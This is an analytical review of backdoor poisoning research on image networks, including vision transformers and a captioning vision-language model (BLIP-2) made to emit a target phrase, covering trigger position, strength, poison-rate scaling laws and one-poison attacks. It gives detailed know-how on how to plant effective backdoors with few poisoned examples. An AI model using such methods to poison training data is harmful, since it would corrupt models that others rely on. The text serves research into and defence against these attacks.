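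A steep learning curve and a low resistance point should often go together, since a model that learns quickly from stamped images should also need fewer of them. They are still different measurements, because the resistance point comes from models trained with different amounts of poison, while a learning curve describes how one model learns from the stamped images it gets.

### Why position may matter differently in a vision transformer

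Most of the networks discussed so far were convolutional. A vision transformer first cuts the image into a grid of square blocks, often 16×16 pixels. Papers on these networks call the blocks "patches", whether or not they contain a trigger. The transformer uses the same calculation to turn each block into a vector, then adds information about the block's position. In later layers, a step called self-attention updates each vector with information from all the others, giving more weight to those that seem relevant.

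If a trigger fills one block exactly and moves to fill another, its vector stays the same apart from the information about position. A network that has learned to react to the trigger's content could therefore still react to it in the new block. If the trigger moves by only a few pixels, it straddles two or four blocks, and none of their vectors will necessarily resemble the original. By this reasoning, a shift of 16 pixels could weaken the backdoor less than a shift of five.

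### Position measurements on vision transformers

In *PASTA*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors with the trigger at one position and then measured the ASR with the trigger at many others. They trained a small network with three convolutional layers on CIFAR-10, using a 3×3 trigger, and tested the trigger at all 900 possible positions. They also used a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet. Its trigger filled one 16×16 block, and they tested the trigger in each of the image's 196 blocks.

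The convolutional network reacted strongly only when the trigger was exactly where it had been in training. Shifting the trigger by a few pixels made the attack success rate (ASR) collapse, as in Li and colleagues' 2020 experiment. Averaged over all positions, the ASR was around 10%, which is probably just the chance level for ten classes.

The vision transformer was far more tolerant of changes in the trigger's position. After training with a solid trigger in the middle of the image, its ASR averaged 99.30% over all the blocks. With a faint trigger, added to the image instead of replacing part of it, the average was 79.76%. Strengthening the faint trigger raised the average to 98.89%, and halving its strength lowered it to 67.01%.

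The place used in training still mattered. Faint triggers trained in the middle did not work well in the four corner blocks, and one trained in the top left corner worked well only in that corner's row and column of blocks. Alternating between two places in training raised the average by about 10 points for three pairs of places nearer the middle. With two opposite corners, the average fell to 68.82%, below the result for a single place in the middle.

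Liu and colleagues attribute the transformer's tolerance to self-attention, but the two networks they compared also differed in many other ways. The networks were trained on different datasets, and only the transformer was pretrained. The convolutional network ended in fully connected layers, which can treat each position separately, while networks such as ResNet average over positions first. Liu and colleagues report that more advanced convolutional networks also showed very little tolerance on a large dataset, which partly answers this objection.

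The trigger also moved in different steps during testing, one pixel at a time in the convolutional network but 16 pixels at a time in the transformer, so in the transformer it always filled a whole block. The experiment therefore did not test patches that cross the border between blocks, as most patches on cropped or photographed images would.

#### A conflicting result for plain stamps

Another comparison in the same paper gives a much lower figure for a vision transformer. Liu and colleagues stamped a solid 16×16 patch in the style of *BadNets* and tested it both in its training position and in every block.

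| Dataset | ASR at the trained place | Average ASR over all blocks | Clean accuracy, unpoisoned → poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.67% | 14.54% | 98.07% → 94.84% |
| CIFAR-100 | 97.77% | 11.24% | 90.65% → 85.28% |
| ImageNet, ten classes | 99.80% | 14.27% | 96.80% → 89.00% |
| ImageNet | 99.93% | 1.17% | 77.34% → 70.23% |

An average of 1.17% on ImageNet is hard to reconcile with the 99.30% from the first experiment, which also used a solid 16×16 trigger on ImageNet. The trigger that averaged 1.17% changed the image about twice as much, so weakness does not explain its low result. Its position during training may explain it. *BadNets* put its patches in a corner, and in the first experiment the faint trigger trained in a corner worked poorly when moved to other blocks. If position is the cause, a vision transformer can be as sensitive to position as a convolutional network, depending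 on where the patch was in training.

Clean accuracy also fell more than in most of the experiments on convolutional networks. It dropped by 3 to 8 points, while the drop in the 2023 grid was usually less than one point.

The attack that gives the paper its name averaged 97.70 to 99.99% over all blocks on the four datasets. Unlike in plain stamping, the attacker runs the whole training process, adjusts the trigger and the network to each other, and trains with the trigger in nine places. The results therefore show that a vision transformer can learn a trigger in every block, but not that it will do so when someone only adds stamped images to its training data. The paper's table shows clean accuracy falling by 3.96 points on ImageNet, although the text gives 2.96 as the largest drop on any dataset.

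### Six positions and four sizes in a model that writes captions

Vision-language models take an image and produce text about it. Lyu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Backdooring Vision-Language Models with Out-of-Distribution Data*, planted a backdoor in models such as BLIP-2, which reads images with a vision transformer and passes the result to a language model. The attack targets a fixed phrase in the caption instead of a class, and the ASR is the share of captions for stamped images that contain the phrase.

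The tests used patches of random noise in four sizes, placed in the four corners, in the middle and at random positions. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) in percent.

| Place | 15×15 pixels | 20×20 | 25×25 | 30×30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper left | 98.6 | 98.7 | 99.1 | 99.9 |
| Upper right | 98.3 | 98.5 | 99.0 | 100.0 |
| Lower left | 98.5 | 99.3 | 99.7 | 99.9 |
| Lower right | 98.7 | 99.8 | 99.8 | 99.9 |
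| Middle | 99.5 | 99.1 | 99.2 | 99.8 |
| Random | 97.2 | 98.6 | 99.1 | 99.9 |

Patch position made almost no difference, and larger patches did slightly better. The training data consisted of 3,000 clean images and 3,000 stamped copies, a poison rate of 50%. Even the smallest patch in the least favorable position reached 97.2%, so neither size nor position could have changed the result much. An experiment with far fewer stamped images might have shown a difference between positions.

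Lyu and colleagues seem to have trained a separate model for each combination. The quality of the captions for clean images differs between almost all the combinations, which would not happen if they had tested a single model with the patch in different places. The figures therefore probably don't show the effect of moving the patch after training, though Lyu and colleagues don't state whether the patch was in the same place in training and testing.

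In this attack, the attacker stamps images and also controls the training, which changes only the part that connects the image reader to the language model and uses extra loss terms to keep the captions accurate. Lyu and colleagues compared it with plainer attacks on BLIP-2. One of these, a white square in the lower right corner, had an ASR of at least 99.2% on three captioning datasets, so the backdoor worked without the extra terms. They were needed to keep captions of clean images accurate. On one dataset, the white square cut a standard caption-quality score for clean images from 113.5 to 50.0, while the score was 115.0 with the full attack.

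On COCO, a large set of captioned photographs, the plain attacks also made the phrase appear in captions for images without a patch. With the white square, the phrase appeared in 32.8% of captions for clean images. With a randomly placed patch, it appeared in 91.5% of captions for stamped images and 69.4% of those for clean ones, so the patch added only about 22 points.

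## A theory of the trade between poison rate and trigger strength

The experiments suggest that a larger or more solid patch can replace some of the poisoned images, but they don't show how many. Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?*, derive the relationship between poison rate and trigger strength for a model simple enough to solve exactly. In their model, an attack with fewer poisoned images needs a stronger trigger, but the required strength grows much more slowly if the model can learn a feature that detects the trigger.

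### Two classes and one trigger

In the theory, an image is a point x in a space with one dimension per pixel value. There are two classes, and their points have the same bell-shaped (Gaussian) spread around different centers. The attacker takes a fraction π of one class, the source class, adds the trigger αv to each point and changes its label to the other class. Here v is a fixed pattern of pixel changes with length 1, and α is the trigger strength, although earlier formulas used α for opacity. If the classes are equally large, a π of 1% is 0.5% of the whole training set.

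The classifier gives each point a score and predicts the source class if the score is positive and the target class if it is negative. Training minimizes the average squared difference between the scores and the labels, +1 and −1. At test time, the attacker adds the same trigger at the same strength to source-class points, and the ASR is the share of them with a negative score.

#### Fixed features: the square law

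Suppose first that the classifier can only multiply each pixel value by a weight and add up the results. This also describes a network in which only the last layer learns.

1. The poisoned points lie a distance α along the trigger direction and have the target label, so training gives that direction a negative weight. The weight is roughly proportional to πα, because π sets how many points pull on it and α how hard each one pulls.
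2. At test time, the trigger moves a point by α in the same direction. This lowers the score by α times the weight, which is proportional to πα².
3. The attack works once the score has fallen by a certain amount, so πα² has to reach a fixed value.

The required strength is therefore proportional to π^(−1/2). With 100 times fewer poisoned images, the trigger has to be 10 times stronger.

#### Learned features: the fourth-power law

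Seddik and Seddik then add one feature that the model can learn:

$$f(x) = w\cdot x + \tfrac{\beta}{2}(u\cdot x)^2 + c$$

The feature measures how far x lies along a direction u and squares the result. If u points along the trigger, the trigger changes the feature by about α² instead of α. As before, training gives the feature a coefficient β, which is now proportional to πα². Multiplying this by the trigger's change of α² means the score falls by an amount proportional to πα⁴. The required strength is therefore proportional to π^(−1/4), so with 100 times fewer poisoned images, the trigger needs to be only about 3.2 times stronger.

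A feature with a random, fixed direction doesn't help much, because in thousands of dimensions that direction is almost perpendicular to the trigger. The proof sets the feature's direction, u, to the one that best detects the trigger. When Seddik and Seddik let training choose u, its overlap with the trigger was 95% of the maximum for a fairly weak trigger and 64% for one four times as strong. By their estimate, the fourth-power law takes over once the overlap exceeds π^(1/4) of the maximum, which is 32% when π is 1%.

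For a model with 93% clean accuracy, their formulas for small π give these trigger strengths for an ASR of 90%, measured in standard deviations of the images along the trigger direction.

| π | Fixed features | Learned feature |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 25 | 6.0 |
| 0.01% | 251 | 19 |

As π approaches zero, neither model can exceed an ASR of 98.5% in this example, however strong the trigger is. The theory also predicts almost no loss of clean accuracy at small poison rates, because the poison makes one class slightly easier to recognize and the other harder by the same amount.

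### How well the measurements fit

Seddik and Seddik tested the laws on a synthetic set and on one pair of classes from each of three image sets: 3s and 8s from MNIST, pullovers and coats from Fashion-MNIST, and ships and birds from CIFAR-10. They say they measured the centers and spread of the real classes and then drew 10,000 artificial points from Gaussian distributions with the same centers and spread. For each π from 1% to 36%, they searched for the weakest trigger that reached an ASR of 60% or 90%.

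Plotted on logarithmic axes, the results had slopes of about −1/2 for the linear model and −1/4 for the model with the learned feature, as predicted. The paper gives these slopes only as round fractions, with no margin of error. In a separate test, a neural network that learned its features also needed a weaker trigger than the same network with frozen features, but the paper reports no slopes for that test.

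The table of individual results allows another check on the square law. If the law holds, the linear model's ASR should depend only on πα², so sorting the results by that product should also sort them by ASR.

| π | α | πα² | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 0.01 | 15% | 7% | 33% |
| 2% | 1 | 0.02 | 16% | 8% | 38% |
| 5% | 1 | 0.05 | 22% | 10% | 50% |
| 1% | 3 | 0.09 | 28% | 10% | 28% |
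| 2% | 3 | 0.18 | 44% | 18% | 52% |
| 1% | 5 | 0.25 | 59% | 25% | 42% |
| 5% | 3 | 0.45 | 82% | 61% | 93% |
| 2% | 5 | 0.50 | 86% | 64% | 87% |
| 5% | 5 | 1.25 | 99% | 97% | 100% |

The predicted order is correct on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST but not on CIFAR-10, where the linear model's clean accuracy was only about 66%. The fourth-power law can be checked this way only on the synthetic set, where the predicted order is also correct. On MNIST, the ASR with the learned feature was at least 97% in all nine cases, so the values are too close together to test the order.

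With a π of 1% and an α of 1 on MNIST, the ASR was 97% with the learned feature and 15% for the linear model without it. The linear model's clean accuracy was 85%, so the 15% is its ordinary error rate and the backdoor did not work.

Changing the poison rate and trigger strength left clean accuracy within a point on every dataset, as the theory predicts. But the two models had different clean accuracies, 97% and 85% on MNIST, which the theory does not predict, because a squared feature can't improve on the best linear classifier for two Gaussian clouds with the same spread. The models or the data must have differed from the theory in some other way, which may also have contributed to the gap in ASR.

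All these tests used two classes, a trigger covering the whole image and a π of at least 1%, or about 50 poisoned points. Patch backdoors have worked on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, with 0.1% of the training set poisoned. The laws are meant for very small poison rates, but these tests used larger ones.

Seddik and Seddik link their result to the finding that backdoors in language models need a nearly constant number of poisoned documents. The link is weak, because their formulas assume unlimited data and include the poison rate but not the number of poisoned examples. For a trigger of fixed strength, the formulas require a fixed poison rate, so a dataset 20 times larger would need 20 times as many poisoned examples. Keeping that number constant would require a trigger 2.1 times stronger.

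### What the laws would mean for patches

None of these tests used a patch, so applying the laws to patches is an inference. At equal contrast, trigger strength grows in proportion to the patch's side length. Doubling the side length should therefore have the same effect as using 4 times as many poisoned images under the square law, or 16 times as many under the fourth-power law. Lowering the opacity from 1 to 0.2 makes the trigger one fifth as strong, so offsetting the change would take 25 or 625 times as many poisoned images.

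Experiments with real patches fit the square law better. When Yang and colleagues lowered the opacity of a 3×3 patch to 0.2, they needed 50 times as many images on CIFAR-10 and 5 times as many on GTSRB. The solid patch might have worked with fewer images than they used, so the true ratios could be higher.

The results in *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (Wang, Xian and colleagues, 2024) allow a stricter test. They put a 2×2 patch in the lower right corner of MNIST digits, where the background is black, so the trigger strength is proportional to the patch's pixel value. A barely visible patch with a value of 1 (out of 255) had an ASR of 72% at a poison rate of 5%. With a value of 5, the ASR was 41% at a poison rate of 0.1% and 92% at 1%.

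A patch five times stronger therefore reached 72% between these two rates, with 5 to 50 times fewer images. The square law predicts 25 times fewer, which is within that range. The fourth-power law predicts 625 times fewer, or about five images, but 60 images gave an ASR of only 41%. Wang and colleagues don't name the network in the second test, so it may not be the ResNet they used in the first.

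The fourth power comes from the squared feature, and most image networks don't square their features. Their units usually respond in proportion to the input once it passes a threshold, so a network can learn to detect a patch without following the fourth-power law.

#### Size against rate

The laws also help explain why Abad and colleagues found patch size more important than poison rate in their grid, while Koffas and colleagues found the opposite. In Abad and colleagues' grid, the patch's width doubled and the poison rate rose fourfold. Doubling the width is equivalent to a fourfold rise in poison rate under the square law, and to a sixteenfold rise under the fourth-power law.

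Koffas and colleagues tripled the patch's width and raised the poison count 34-fold. Tripling the width has the same effect as multiplying the poison count by 9 under the square law and by 81 under the fourth-power law. Their ranking fits the square law, which predicts a larger effect from the added poison than from the wider patch.

The theory predicts the opposite for the grid, because its networks were mostly frozen and should have followed the square law. But the ASR had already leveled off in parts of both experiments, so neither ranking is good evidence for either law.

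### Why some triggers need less strength

In both laws, the required strength also depends on the direction of the trigger. Seddik and Seddik capture this with the quantity

$$T = \sqrt{v^\top \Sigma^{-1} v}$$

where Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how much the images of a class vary in every direction. The required α is proportional to 1/T. If v is one of the main axes of the cloud, T is 1 divided by the standard deviation along that axis. A trigger is therefore cheap where images vary little, since even a small change stands out from the natural variation there.

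The formula and the proofs by Seddik and Seddik show that a trigger needs more poison or more strength in directions where images vary a lot, though they claim the reverse in their text. In their experiments on image data, they chose the direction of greatest variation for every trigger, which by the formula requires the most poison or strength.

#### White patches in black corners

The clearest case is MNIST's black corners, where pixels are 0 in almost every image, so the variance is close to zero and T is extremely large. To keep T finite, Seddik and Seddik add 0.0001 to every variance, which treats an always-black pixel as having a standard deviation of 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. A pixel near the middle that varied independently with a standard deviation of 0.3 would need a change 30 times as large to produce the same T.

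This fits Abad and colleagues' finding that small white patches worked in the corners of MNIST images but not in the middle. It also fits the 72% attack success rate that Wang and colleagues got from a patch with a pixel value of 1.

Variance may also explain why green worked better than black or white on photographs in the grid. The red, green and blue values in a photograph mostly rise and fall together, so photographs vary more in brightness than in color. On a gray background, a black or white patch changes only the brightness, while the green patch changes almost only the color. The green patch makes a change about 30% as large, but it would still stand out more if photographs vary less than 30% as much in that color direction as in brightness. Nobody has tested this on the grid's images.

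#### The 2024 analysis

Wang and colleagues had already proved that the direction of least variance is best for the attacker when each class is a Gaussian cloud and the poison rate is fixed. They count an attack as successful if, as the training set grows, the poisoned model's errors on both clean and triggered inputs shrink as fast as a clean model's errors.

By this standard, the trigger's length has to grow at least in proportion to √(ln n), where n is the number of training examples. Going from a thousand examples to a million raises the required length by a factor of only 1.4. If the data don't vary at all in some direction, a trigger of any length works in that direction.

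The prediction was tested on simulated two-dimensional points. The error on triggered inputs was lowest when the trigger pointed in the direction of less variance. That direction was also perpendicular to the line between the two class centers, so the trigger moved points neither toward nor away from the other class. The test can't separate the effect of this from the effect of low variance.

In *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026) reached the same conclusion with a different theory, in which the number of dimensions is comparable to the number of training examples. They also checked it on a ResNet-18 trained on two CIFAR-10 classes, using whole-image triggers along different axes of the data. At equal strength, the triggers worked best along the axes with the least variance.

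### When a stronger training trigger makes the attack weaker

Seddik and Seddik always use the same trigger strength in training and at test time. Flynn and colleagues instead keep the test trigger fixed, as a sticker of a given size would be, and vary the training trigger. For a linear model trained with squared loss, the weight that the model learns for the trigger direction has the form

$$\frac{a\,\alpha}{b + c\,\alpha^2}$$

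where a, b and c don't depend on α. The weight grows with α at first, peaks at α = √(b/c) and then falls. A very strong training trigger moves the poisoned points so far that a small weight is enough to classify them correctly, and the model then responds less to the weaker trigger at test time.

This agrees with the square law. Seddik and Seddik derive a formula for fixed features that has almost the same shape and peaks where πα²T² is about 2. In both theories, the best training strength for a fixed test trigger is roughly proportional to π^(−1/2) when the poison rate is low. When the test trigger grows along with the training trigger, the larger movement at test time makes up for the smaller weight, so the ASR levels off instead of falling.

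Flynn and colleagues found the same peak on ResNet-18 with a 2×2 corner patch, poisoning 5% of the training set and averaging over 25 runs. Lin and colleagues also found it when they tested mismatched patches; the best training patch was slightly fainter than the test patch.

Clean accuracy on ResNet-18 rose with the strength of the training trigger. According to the theory, this happens because strongly triggered points are easy to separate from clean ones, so they distort the rest of the classifier less. In the MNIST experiment by Wang and colleagues, clean accuracy also rose, from 82% with a pixel value of 1 to 99% with a value of 30.

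Their CIFAR-10 results look similar, with the ASR rising from 51% to 99% over the same pixel values, but are hard to interpret. A patch with a pixel value of 1 is almost black and usually changes a photograph more than a patch with a value of 30. If the patch replaced the original pixels, as they describe, a higher pixel value did not mean a stronger trigger.

### When one poisoned example is enough

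Wang and colleagues left open whether an attack can work when the poison rate shrinks toward zero. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues, 2025) proves that an attack can work with a single poisoned example if the example's length, measured in the same way as trigger strength, is large enough.

The poisoned example is a random vector of length r with the target label, rather than a stamped image. At test time, the attacker adds a multiple of the same vector to the input. The attacker doesn't need to see the training data, but must know the length R of the longest training example, the number of examples n, the training method and its settings, the network's design, and a limit B on the size of its outputs. For neural networks, the attacker also needs a bound on how quickly the output changes near the poisoned example.

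The proof for a linear classifier compares how strongly the poisoned example and the clean examples influence the weights. The goal of training is to give every example a score of at least 1 in favor of its label. Examples that score below 1 influence the weights, and the parameter C controls how strongly.

1. If the poisoned example falls short, its own pull adds Cr² to its score.
2. The clean examples can pull the other way. A random direction is nearly perpendicular to most images, so if τ is the largest cosine between it and any of them, each clean example can subtract at most CτRr.
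3. If Cr² − CnτRr is greater than 1, the poisoned example can't fall short after all. Solving for r gives

$$r > \tfrac12\left(n\tau R + \sqrt{n^2\tau^2R^2 + 4/C}\right)$$

At test time, a clean input's score is at least −B, and adding B copies of the poisoned vector raises it by at least B. The score is then at least zero, so the model assigns the input to the target class.

#### The lengths this requires

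The length needed for the guarantee is very large because it grows almost in proportion to n. For the image sets that Peinemann and colleagues used, a 95% guarantee would take an r of about 145R with 1,000 MNIST images and 4,400R with 50,000 CIFAR-10 images. Under the square law, the length needed for a single poisoned example among n would grow only in proportion to √n. The guaranteed length grows faster because the proof allows for the worst case, in which all the clean examples pull against the poisoned one, while in practice many of their pulls cancel out.

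In experiments, the attack worked with much shorter vectors. On CIFAR-10, with the classes merged into vehicles and animals, the poisoned example was no longer than the longest training image, and the test trigger was about four times that length. The model classified every triggered test image as the target class. Across the datasets, the poisoned example reduced clean accuracy at most modestly.

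A trigger four times as long as the longest image is still far stronger than any small patch. A 3×3 patch can change a CIFAR-10 image by at most 9.4% of the length of an all-white image. If the longest training image is close to all white, the test trigger was over 40 times stronger than the strongest possible 3×3 patch, and adding the trigger to an image would push many of its pixels outside the normal range.

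#### Unused pixels

The required length is much smaller if the attacker knows a direction in which clean images have no component, such as a pixel that is black in every image. The clean examples then can't counteract the poisoned one, and r only has to exceed 1/√C, regardless of training set size. With C set to 1, as in the experiments, and pixel values from 0 to 1, two white pixels in an always-black corner would be enough in training, though the test trigger may still have to be B times as long.

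For linear models, Peinemann and colleagues also prove that such a backdoor leaves every prediction on clean data unchanged. They checked this by adding an extra input that was zero in all the clean data, and found no difference, to two decimal places, between the clean and poisoned models on 100 test examples.

The guarantee for neural networks is narrower, covering only wide, fully connected networks whose weights stay near their random starting values during training, which is close to the case of fixed features. It does not cover convolutional networks, and the random triggers in the image experiments spread over the whole image. In Hayase and Oh's tests on a convolutional network, one ordinary image with a 3×3 patch had almost no effect.
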